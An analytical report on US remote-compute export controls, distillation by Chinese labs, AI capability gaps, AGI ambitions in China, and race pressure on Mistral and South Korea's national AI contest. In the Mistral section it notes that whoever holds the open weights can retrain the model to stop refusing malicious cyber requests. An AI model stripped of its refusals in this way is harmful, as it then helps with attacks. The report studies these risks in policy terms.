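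A lab can do useful work with 750 H100s, but it can't train a frontier model from scratch with them in a reasonable time. Meituan pre-trained LongCat-2.0 on 35 trillion tokens. At the rate estimated earlier for Nvidia's H800, about 234,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, pre-training on that many tokens would take 8.2 million chip-hours. The H800 does calculations about as fast as the H100, so 750 H100s would need around 15 months.

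The rule's other main provisions are these:

- A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies in large volumes has 90 days to get a licence. Guidance that the bureau issued on 1 December gives the date as 17 February 2027, VOA reports. The operator must hold the licence by then, and an application alone isn't enough.
- Chips that were already on their way on 19 November can travel under the old rules if the delivery is complete by 21 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).
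- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the size of the data centre. American companies are exempt if they file regular reports.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in a shop or a video feed, are exempt. ByteDance should therefore be able to keep renting chips to pick videos for TikTok, but above the threshold it would need a licensed operator to train Doubao.

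The rule still applies if a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model on behalf of a Chinese one. The bureau also presumes that a supplier knows about the Chinese customer if the data centre won't disclose enough about whom it serves.

AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide by a Chinese law firm, says that the text doesn't settle whether the 12 million applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to each customer, ten labs could each rent just under 750 H100s from the same operator. That would be too few for any of them to pre-train a frontier model, but enough to refine existing models and answer users' questions.

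The rule may give Chinese labs another reason to publish their weights. The rule covers computing power supplied to or for a Chinese company. A cloud company in Frankfurt that downloads an open Kimi model and runs it for German customers supplies no computing power to Moonshot, so it probably needs no licence under this part of the rule. Moonshot would find it harder to rent enough chips in Frankfurt to serve the same customers itself.

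The rule changed companies' behavior before its first deadline. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries on the list, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a report that the region now has more computing capacity than it can rent out. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

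American labs do not need such permission. They can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can pay for, power and get delivered, so a lab in San Francisco that feels pressure from a rival can usually spend more to move faster. After February, Moonshot may be unable to do this no matter how much it is willing to spend.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer use less computing power by learning from someone else's finished model. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are the most useful, because they teach the weaker model how to reach a result. Without them, the developer has to pay experts to write examples, or have its model attempt each problem many times and reward the attempts that succeed, which takes a lot of compute.

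In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI's claim doesn't establish that Moonshot directed them.

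Moonshot has denied that distillation explains how well Kimi K3 performs. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Several other leading Chinese labs also deny that their progress comes from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

Moonshot's explanation and the American accusations could both be true. A better architecture mostly helps in pre-training, while distillation mostly helps afterwards, so a developer can benefit from both. Outsiders can't inspect the logs behind Anthropic's count, and Anthropic gains if customers and officials think its rivals depend on copying. But one of Reuters' unnamed sources also says that Moonshot distils, and that it has turned to Google's and Meta's models because it has become harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

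If each of the 200 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 200 billion tokens, shared among several companies. That is about 0.6% of what Meituan used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, though it could supply a great deal of material for post-training.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told VOA that blocking distillation will take effect sooner, because it interferes with the post-training of smaller updates between major releases. He said limits on overseas computing power matter more for the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. A lab that loses both distillation and overseas computing power has to do more of its post-training with its own compute just as compute becomes harder to rent.

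American developers have made copying harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning and by detecting suspicious use. They can't block it completely, because someone distilling a model through a small account looks much like an ordinary paying customer.

### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Reuters' account of the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot relies on anonymous sources. Two of them said that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but hadn't. One said that better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. The same person said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new American rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

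The new rule is unlikely to explain why Z.ai missed its November target, because it took effect only on the 19th. Distillation and ordinary engineering trouble are more plausible causes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and a model that large is hard to train even with plenty of chips. Company insiders also have some reason to blame Washington for a delay.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November while customers waited for the flagship. It built the new version on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and claims that a new design lets this model perform as well as ones with two to three trillion parameters. One would expect a smaller update like this from a company that is under pressure to release something and can't finish its main project.

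Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations said that the usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 months or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, and that capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. Kimi K4 might then come out around the middle of 2027 instead of in January.

Moonshot may keep some access to computing power. It has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. The 12 million threshold also applies in Europe, so a large data centre there would need a licence to serve Moonshot, though the company could get smaller amounts of computing power without one.

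The delays won't affect all Chinese labs equally. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Alibaba has its own cloud business and the money to buy domestic chips, but Moonshot rents the compute it trains on. Moonshot could therefore fall several places in the domestic race even if the rule delays the average Chinese lab by only a few months.

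### How far behind Chinese models are

People measure the *capability gap* in months or in points. A gap of six months means the best Chinese model today is about as good as the best American model was six months ago. A gap in points is the difference between two models' scores on an index that combines many tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, so a lag of one month corresponds to roughly 1.2 points.

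| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months | Approximate points on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 9 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and American models, if limits on distillation slow Chinese labs further | Up to 9 | Up to 11 |

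Tom's Hardware is also the source for the Mozilla and Epoch estimates. The points in the last column are conversions, not measured scores, and they assume that American models keep improving at the recent rate.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. That range overlaps with Mozilla's and Epoch's, but a model's lag on cyber tasks can be shorter or longer than its lag in other work.

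In November, the best public American model on Artificial Analysis's own index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that scored between them. The 18-point gap isn't directly comparable with Epoch's estimate because the two indexes use different scales. Dividing 18 by Epoch's annual rate would give a lag of about 15 months, more than twice what Epoch found when it compared two slightly older models.

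Developers' own claims are the least useful evidence because each developer chooses the tests and the models it is compared with. Baidu compared Ernie 5.0 with American models that Google and OpenAI had already replaced. But not every company exaggerates. ByteDance's co-founder expects technical parity only in 2029 or 2030, which is more pessimistic than any of the outside estimates.

In early August, newspapers wrote that Kimi K3 was about as good as the most expensive American models. By November, Tom's Hardware wrote about a gap of up to nine months. Most of that change has causes other than Chinese models falling further behind during the autumn.

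Estimates of the gap differ partly because people made the comparison at different times. Suppose a lab releases a model that is three months behind the frontier, then releases nothing for six months while American labs keep improving. Its lag is three months at release and nine months just before its next release. Those two figures span almost the whole range of published estimates. The August articles compared American models with Chinese ones that were days or weeks old. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and neither GLM-5.5 nor Kimi K4 had appeared.

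Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Some of the wider gap on its index therefore comes from a weakness that Chinese models already had but the old index didn't measure.

The nine-month figure is also a forecast. Tom's Hardware says the gap would grow to an estimated nine months if limits on distillation slow Chinese labs further, but doesn't explain who made the estimate or how. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is a better guide to the gap in the autumn. The gap has probably widened since, because Anthropic has released a stronger model, but nobody has shown by how much.

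The same arithmetic suggests that a longer release cycle would put Moonshot further behind on average, even if every new model were three months behind the frontier on release. With a new model every six months, its lag would run from three months to nine and average six, while with a new model every 12 months it would run from three months to 15 and average nine. The extra three months equal between three and four points on Epoch's index. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole, because another lab may release something in the meantime.

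The gap also varies by type of model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still the highest-ranked open-weight model in the world. Among models small enough to run on a personal computer, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B scores 20 on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November. Until then, Chinese developers had faced little foreign competition in this market.

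### Whether the controls weaken the race

The controls could reduce race pressure by leaving Chinese labs too far behind to catch up. In the earlier example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, a Chinese lab far behind the American leader had nothing to gain by cutting corners on safety, and the leader could be completely safe and still win. If the controls widen the gap, both sides have less reason to hurry.

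This argument holds only if the gap is very large, and six or seven months is not. A lab that is half a year behind can catch up if a rival has a bad training run or pauses for safety reasons. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were behind took somewhat more risks, though the evidence is weak. The argument also applies only to competition with American labs. If every Chinese developer lost six months, Z.ai would still be within a few weeks of Moonshot and would have the same reasons to hurry.

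The controls could also intensify the race by making self-reliance urgent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule stops Chinese companies from bypassing the existing restrictions. A Chinese lab could reasonably conclude that Washington will close any other route it finds, and that only Chinese chips are safe to depend on. Moonshot's plan to approach Chinese chipmakers and DeepSeek's work on Huawei's software are consistent with that conclusion.

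But most of this urgency concerns hardware. It pushes Huawei to release chips sooner and labs to rewrite their code, which takes engineers away from the next model, so self-reliance slows model releases in the short run. Chan expects it to make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, the controls will become much less effective at slowing Chinese labs around the time those labs are able to move faster.

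The urgency could spread to model development if labs start competing to match the frontier using only Chinese chips. Chan says that "the real benchmark going forward" will be how well models perform when trained entirely on those chips. The first lab to match the frontier that way would win customers, investors and probably official favour. If the unconfirmed insider account of Huawei's Pangu team is accurate, the need to prove that domestic chips work has already led that team to cut corners, and such a competition would put other teams under the same pressure.

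The February deadline may also add some pressure. A lab that expects to lose an overseas cluster on 17 February has a strong reason to finish pre-training there first and postpone work that needs fewer chips, including much of its testing. The delay does no harm if the lab still runs those tests before release. No one has reported a lab postponing tests for this reason, and some data centres may get licences and keep operating.

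The controls seem to have reduced what Chinese labs can do more than their reasons to hurry, and they may even make each release matter more. If Moonshot can release only one major model a year, a disappointing one could leave it with little to show investors until the next, while a competitor with plenty of chips can release a better version within weeks. Moonshot might therefore test Kimi K4 more thoroughly. But if DeepSeek or Alibaba is about to publish something better, Moonshot might release K4 early, before a year's work loses its value.

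## Whether Chinese firms are trying to build AGI first

How much risk a company will take to release a model early depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose a company is worth 100, and shortening its tests raises its chance of coming first by 10 percentage points but adds a 2% chance of an accident that destroys the company. The added risk costs it 2 on average, so shortening the tests is worthwhile only if coming first is worth more than 20. A few months of extra sales are unlikely to be worth a fifth of the company. But a company that expects the first AGI to give it control of whole industries might value coming first at 1,000, and would then accept a much larger chance of an accident.

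A company that wants to build AGI will feel pressure to build it first only if it also thinks that AGI could come fairly soon, that whoever builds it first will keep a lasting advantage, and that it has a real chance of being first. Several Chinese executives say they want AGI. It is much harder to find one who expects the first company to build it to gain a decisive advantage, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, whose views are the best documented, seems to expect that it won't.

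### The case that China is running other races

Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of building AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Chinese companies also want excellent models, but he thinks they talk less about AGI as a turning point in history and compete more over efficiency, adoption and physical products.

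Chan's examples of efficiency are techniques that get similar answers from less hardware. Alibaba and Moonshot use *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A number stored in 4 bits takes a quarter of the memory of one in 16, so the model can run on fewer chips. On adoption, Chan points out that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

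The physical products include a phone from ByteDance and ZTE with an assistant that can operate apps by itself, and robotaxis that Baidu is introducing in cities around the world. In testimony to Congress in April, Chan (2026) added that the robot maker Unitree had announced making more than 5,000 humanoid robots the year before. He also said that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and don't aim to achieve AGI.

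Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, had gone further in September 2025 in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. They added that China's leaders hadn't made AGI a national priority, that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it, and that American companies were using fear of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

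Races over products create pressure too. A phone assistant that can order food and buy tickets can do harm if its developer releases it too early. But the prize is smaller than in a race to AGI, and if ByteDance loses to Huawei on this year's phones, it can try again next year.

### What the official plans ask for

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI Plus, the government's main AI programme. AI agents and devices with AI built in should reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Companies could meet both targets with models that fall well short of AGI or are a year behind the best American ones.

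China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists. The plan makes only a modest reference to AGI, encouraging the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", in the translation given by Johanna Costigan. The government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI.

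The specialists interpret this line differently. Costigan argues that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, emphasises how many uses a system has, while American definitions usually emphasise human-like intelligence. Paul Triolo translates it as artificial general intelligence and seems struck that the plan includes it. The term is also the ordinary Chinese name for AGI, so the wording alone can't show that officials mean something more modest.

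Local officials have also asked for practical uses. On 8 October 2026, the first working day after a national holiday, Guangdong's party secretary visited Tencent's headquarters. ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI as Tencent Recruits 28-Year-Old Ex-OpenAI Scientist* (2026) reports that the province wants its factories to become a testing ground for AI. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, sat beside the company's chief executive at the meeting.

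China hasn't clearly adopted AI faster than the United States, however. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys that disagree. In 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones told the software company SAS that they used generative AI. McKinsey found almost no difference in 2025. Later that year Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. These results weaken the claim that China has already won the race to adopt AI while America pursues AGI, but they don't show what Beijing is aiming for.

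### What company leaders say

Chan names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to his account.

Liang gave his fullest explanation in May 2026, in a four-hour online meeting with investors. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, published English excerpts from a leaked transcript. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and Bloomberg hadn't verified it either, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. But they also report that DeepSeek paused its second funding round partly because online accounts of Liang's remarks had frustrated him, which suggests that at least some of the remarks were real.

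According to the transcript, Liang wants each new model to be useful to DeepSeek before anyone else, because he thinks a model that speeds up DeepSeek's own research is the fastest route to AGI. He wants to solve *continual learning* first, which is a model's ability to keep learning after training. He expects AGI to arrive gradually, with "no critical point", but thinks progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research.

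Acceleration can put pressure on a lab even if there is no finishing line. Imagine a lab that always stays six months behind the leader:

- If capability doubles every year, the lab has 71% of the leader's capability.
- If capability doubles every six months, it has 50%.
- If capability doubles every three months, it has 25%.

The same delay sets a lab back more as progress speeds up, so someone who expects AI to accelerate AI research has a reason to hurry now.

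Yet Liang doesn't seem to think the leader will win everything. He told investors that model companies couldn't make windfall profits because there were so many of them and their differences needn't be large. He expects three or four serious competitors to remain in China. He also said DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped, a plan he would have little reason to make if he thought the first AGI would settle the contest.

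DeepSeek still reacts to American releases. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), reporters at The Information, write that Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" DeepSeek and led to its first outside fundraising. If they are right, this is better evidence of pressure from the United States than anything Liang has said about AGI, though it doesn't show that the pressure made DeepSeek less careful.

Eddie Wu's public statements are more ambitious than Liang's. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, he called AGI a certainty but only a starting point. He said the final goal was artificial superintelligence, AI that improves itself and surpasses people in every respect. Alibaba rents out the computing power that such systems would need, so Wu's forecast also helps sell its cloud services.

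Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent, wants AGI but describes a slower contest. In June 2026 he said the most important task was to build a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to a machine-translated transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*. He rejected the view, which he associates with Silicon Valley, that AI will take everyone's job within a year or two. He compared the present to the 1970s, when the personal computer was new, and predicted that many different products would succeed. In Han and colleagues' model, a long race like this gives developers more reason to be careful.

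A colleague had just asked Yao whether Tencent was slow, which also gave him a reason to call the race long. Zheng and Liao's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* presents his remarks as a reply to critics. Tencent has meanwhile given Yao more control over its research. OhmyNews' *AGI로 가는 길, 텐센트와 딥시크의 공동노선*, a Korean opinion column, reports that the company closed its AI Lab in March 2026 and in July put its language and multimodal teams into one department under Yao.

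The independent labs also talk about AGI. In January 2026 Z.ai and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates much of the discussion. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said AGI was worth investing in because it would take sustained effort over a long time. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, quoted a conversation with his company's chatbot, Kimi, to argue that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress.

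Yang's remark matters most for safety because it is an argument against stopping. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai all name AGI as an aim, so companies with this goal are no longer exceptions. Chan's claims about the government are better supported than those about the companies.

### Who they expect to come first

At AGI-Next, the moderator asked how likely the world's leading AI company was to be Chinese in three to five years. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called even that very optimistic. Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "below 20 percent". Yao thought the probability was "quite high", provided China could solve its chip problems and more researchers would take risks on unproven ideas.

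Lin estimated the chance of success, and a company can still pursue a goal it will probably miss. If the prize were worth 1,000, a 20% chance of winning it would be worth 200. But Lin's 20% covered all Chinese companies together. Split equally among five developers, it would give each a 4% chance, worth 40. The hope of winning may therefore motivate a Chinese lab less than an American one, even if both expect the same prize.

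Baidu's Robin Li sounds least like someone racing to AGI. In May 2024 he told a technology conference in Paris that AGI was more than ten years away. Baidu's share buybacks and new dividend fit that forecast. But Li spoke before DeepSeek released R1, and he may have changed his mind since, as he did about open models.

Leaders of American AI firms have predicted AGI much sooner. Costigan notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January that something equivalent could come within 12 to 24 months. Liang and Yao have the same goal as Altman, but neither has publicly committed to a date that close.

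### What plans, speeches and budgets can show

The official plans are weak evidence about private labs because they leave those labs a lot of freedom. Ben Murphy, another contributor to DigiChina, says the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more autonomy over which technical approaches to pursue in state-funded projects. Charles Sun says the state influences companies through subsidies and purchasing rather than ordering them to build particular models. The Ministry of Finance, for example, has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when government bodies compare bids. That gives Z.ai a good reason to support Huawei's chips but doesn't require it to give up on AGI.

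Chinese companies could race to build AGI without a government plan for it. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say American companies are doing so, though they describe the Trump administration as rather sceptical about AGI. Without a state AGI project, however, Chinese labs are unlikely to get unlimited public money. In the leaked transcript, Liang says the government won't give him "a single cent". State investors have put money into DeepSeek, but in return for shares.

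Beijing also treats some of these researchers as a strategic asset. Semafor reports that it is restricting overseas travel for AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for nuclear scientists. The restrictions may be a sign that Beijing wants more from AI than ordinary tools for factories, but they don't prove that it has adopted AGI as a goal. Officials could also be trying to stop rivals from hiring staff away from valuable companies.

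Executives' statements have the opposite weakness, because it is easy to claim to be pursuing AGI and the claim can attract money and staff. A researcher with several job offers may prefer the lab with the most ambitious goal. These incentives explain some companies' statements better than others'. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that in May 2023 DeepSeek's parent company wanted to build human-level AI. That was three years before DeepSeek took outside money, so Liang didn't invent the goal to please investors. He might still have used it to recruit, since he was starting a new lab in 2023.

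Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that Liang also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first funding round, around 40% of the total. The investment helped him keep control, so it doesn't prove what he wants to do with the company. But control matters more to him if he intends to spend on research that other shareholders might refuse to fund.

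Other companies may have reasons to say less about AGI than they believe. Costigan writes that Chinese developers have learned from government signals that they can discuss AGI as long as they don't treat it as the only purpose of AI. A Tencent executive who expected AGI in three years might therefore still talk to party officials about AI's uses in factories. Public statements could exaggerate the ambitions of start-ups and hide those of platform companies such as Tencent.

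Chinese companies' lower spending is just as hard to interpret, because they can't freely buy the best chips. At AGI-Next, Lin said that American labs put a huge amount of computing power into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to meet delivery commitments. Liang made a similar complaint at an investor meeting, according to minutes that Zhang quotes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Money is short too. Liu reports that China has fewer venture investors and that start-ups such as Z.ai and MiniMax went public early partly for that reason.

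Chan accepts that necessity partly explains the Chinese approach. This weakens his evidence on efficiency, because a lab racing to AGI with too few chips would also try to get more from each one. Open-weight models also fit both explanations, since they spread a developer's work and let other companies supply the chips. Physical products are the best evidence that Chinese firms have different goals, because a company that spends its engineers' time on phones and cars has less left for AGI. But much of this work comes from Unitree and the carmakers, which were never likely to build AGI.

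Total spending also doesn't reflect the research that may matter most. Liang told investors that exploring continual learning needs ideas and very few chips. Anyone at DeepSeek can try it, and he doesn't assign a full-time team. If he is right, a company could be pursuing AGI seriously with a small research budget. But DeepSeek doesn't have many chips, which gives him a reason to say this, and an idea that works in a small experiment usually still needs a large training run.

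### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Several things could happen over the next few years that would fit one explanation much better than the others.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A lab gets many more chips and uses most of them for research | A shortage of chips had been hiding its ambition |
| A lab gets many more chips and uses most of them to serve customers | Selling products comes first |
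| A lab stops talking about AGI once it has raised the money it needs | The talk was mostly for investors |
| Tencent moves its best researchers to factory projects after officials ask | Official plans do steer private labs |
| A lab takes the lead and keeps its best model for its own researchers | It expects a lasting advantage from being first |

How a lab divides new chips between research and serving customers would be especially informative about its goals. Suppose a lab uses 900 of its 1,000 chips to serve customers and 100 for research, then gets another 1,000. If 800 of the new chips go to research, the earlier split was a poor guide to the lab's goals. If 900 go to serving customers, the earlier split probably reflected what the lab wanted. Liu mentions reports that Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek conditional approval to buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips, so figures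 on how each company used them would provide a small test.

Outsiders can already see whether a lab publishes its best models, and DeepSeek's open models suggest that Liang doesn't expect a lead of a few months to decide who controls AGI, at least at the present level of capability. If he is right that a good model speeds up research, publishing one helps rivals such as Moonshot and Alibaba build the next. A founder who thought a short lead would be decisive would be unlikely to give them that help. Fan and Li report that Liang promised investors he would keep developing open models.

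This evidence would be stronger if DeepSeek were ahead of American labs. A lab that is months behind gives up less by publishing its model, because its American competitors learn less from it. A better test would be whether a Chinese lab that had built the world's most capable model chose to share it.

Alibaba may face a version of this choice sooner. Chorzempa says it could take a more closed direction and that the Five-Year Plan wouldn't prevent this. Alibaba might close its models only to charge for them, so closing them wouldn't show that it was racing to superintelligence. But a company that wants revenue sells access to its best model as soon as it can. If Alibaba instead kept its best model from paying customers and used it to build the next one, that would be strong evidence that the company is acting on Wu's talk of superintelligence.

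## Developers outside the United States and China

A developer in Paris or Seoul is even less likely than Alibaba to be the first to build the world's most capable model. But it may have customers who want a supplier from their own country, and those customers will often accept a less capable model if it meets their needs.

Suppose a government will pay for a chatbot from any domestic company whose model scores at least 90% as high as the best foreign one. A company at 92% gains nothing from this contract by hurrying to 96%. If it has no domestic rival, it can also test for another three months without losing the contract. Foreign companies can't bid, so in Armstrong and colleagues' model the company has a huge lead and can take every safety precaution and still win.

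The pressure returns if several domestic companies meet the standard and the government wants only one of them, or when foreign models improve. If the standard is 90% of the best foreign score and that score rises from 100 to 120 in a year, the required score rises from 90 to 108. A company that scored 92 must then gain 16 points to keep its contract. Government demand can therefore remove much of the reward for being first, but developers still have to keep up with foreign models.

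| Developer | Who pays | What it sells | What it competes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Private investors and customers | AI models and software | Customers who fear losing access to American models |
| LG AI Research (South Korea) | LG Group, with state support | AI for industry | One of two places as a national developer |
| NAVER (South Korea) | Its own sales | Search advertising, shopping, cloud | Korean users and public clients |
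| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | State-linked and American investors, and customers | Cloud services and data centres | Regional clients and American partners |

### Mistral

t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026) describes Mistral as the European Union's only globally competitive AI lab, though one whose previous models had disappointed. Mistral previewed its new flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia processors.

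Mistral says Mistral Large 4 scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index but lower than the best Chinese ones, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It scored below Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early results on a software test. On a test of legal work, it beat Kimi K3 and tripled Astra's score, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*.

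In September Mistral raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The company calls the round the largest ever equity raise for a European technology firm. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend more than €3 billion on chips and data centres every two days, so Mistral can't win by outspending them.

Mistral pitches itself to customers mostly on access. Guillaume Lample, its co-founder and chief scientist, told Journal du Net that some clients can't defend themselves with closed models because they have little or no access to them. His colleague Pierre Stock added that a model is much harder to cut off once people have copied its weights across the internet. Their worry has some basis. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's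 Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release. Mistral also signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January.

Because of this demand, Mistral benefits from offering what American labs hold back. When an American lab restricts a model's cyber abilities because it considers them too dangerous, a company that promises unlimited use becomes more attractive. Mistral can therefore face pressure to release a risky capability even when it has no chance of developing it first.

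Mistral admits that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, so about 34 in every 1,000 get through. The figure is also a poor guide to what happens after release, because someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

As precautions, Mistral monitored use during the preview, automatically blocked malicious requests, and planned to let security companies and state authorities test the model's cyber abilities before the full release. But it was still training the model during the preview, so at least some of these testers probably saw an earlier version than the one it published. Before training was finished, it had also announced that it would publish the weights on 27 October. Setting a date that early for an irreversible step looks like race pressure, although Mistral missed the date by two days and may have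 been willing to miss it by more.

Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, had published no full safety framework by June, so outsiders can't tell what test result would have stopped the release. The EU's AI Act may require more. It exempts open models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. If each of Mistral's processors did 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a third of them useful, the cluster would pass that threshold in about three months. Mistral's documentation doesn't make clear whether Large 4 falls into the systemic-risk category.

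### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's government picks its national developers by knocking them out in rounds. It launched the contest in June 2025 with the aim of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The rounds so far, and the one still to come, are these:

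- In January 2026 the government cut five teams to three. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage survived, while NAVER Cloud and NC AI went out.
- The government then opened a fourth place, which went to another start-up, Motif Technologies.
- In August it eliminated Motif.
- In February 2027 it plans to choose two finalists from the remaining three.

In January, the judges gave up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user feedback, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. Safety was not scored separately, though the experts may have considered it. The rules also required teams to train original models from scratch, and the science ministry said NAVER had fine-tuned existing overseas ones.

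The August result shows that a state contest can reward something other than the most capable model. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that Motif was eliminated despite strong scores on global benchmarks. LG survived with the lowest benchmark score of the four teams, having come first with the experts and the public.

LG still reacted to its poor score. In November it released K-EXAONE 2.5, an update that raised its result on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, from 16.9 to 74.6. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) attributes LG's current emphasis on benchmark scores to the August result. The update supports two languages, down from ten in its predecessor. A team preparing for a test would naturally drop languages that don't improve its score, though LG may have had other reasons.

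In LG's own tests, the update roughly matches DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's lighter model, and trails Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by about five points on software repair. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that LG wants a model with "frontier-level performance" by January. The final evaluation is a month later. No one has reported that LG shortened its safety tests to meet the January target.

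The contest has the features that make a race dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The teams are close, with SK Telecom scoring 70.6 in August and Upstage 69.9. They also have reason to mind losing, as Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, admitted that the contest "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated" (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Each finalist will have the use of 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027, about a quarter of the number Mistral used for Large 4, so the title of national developer may be worth more than the hardware.

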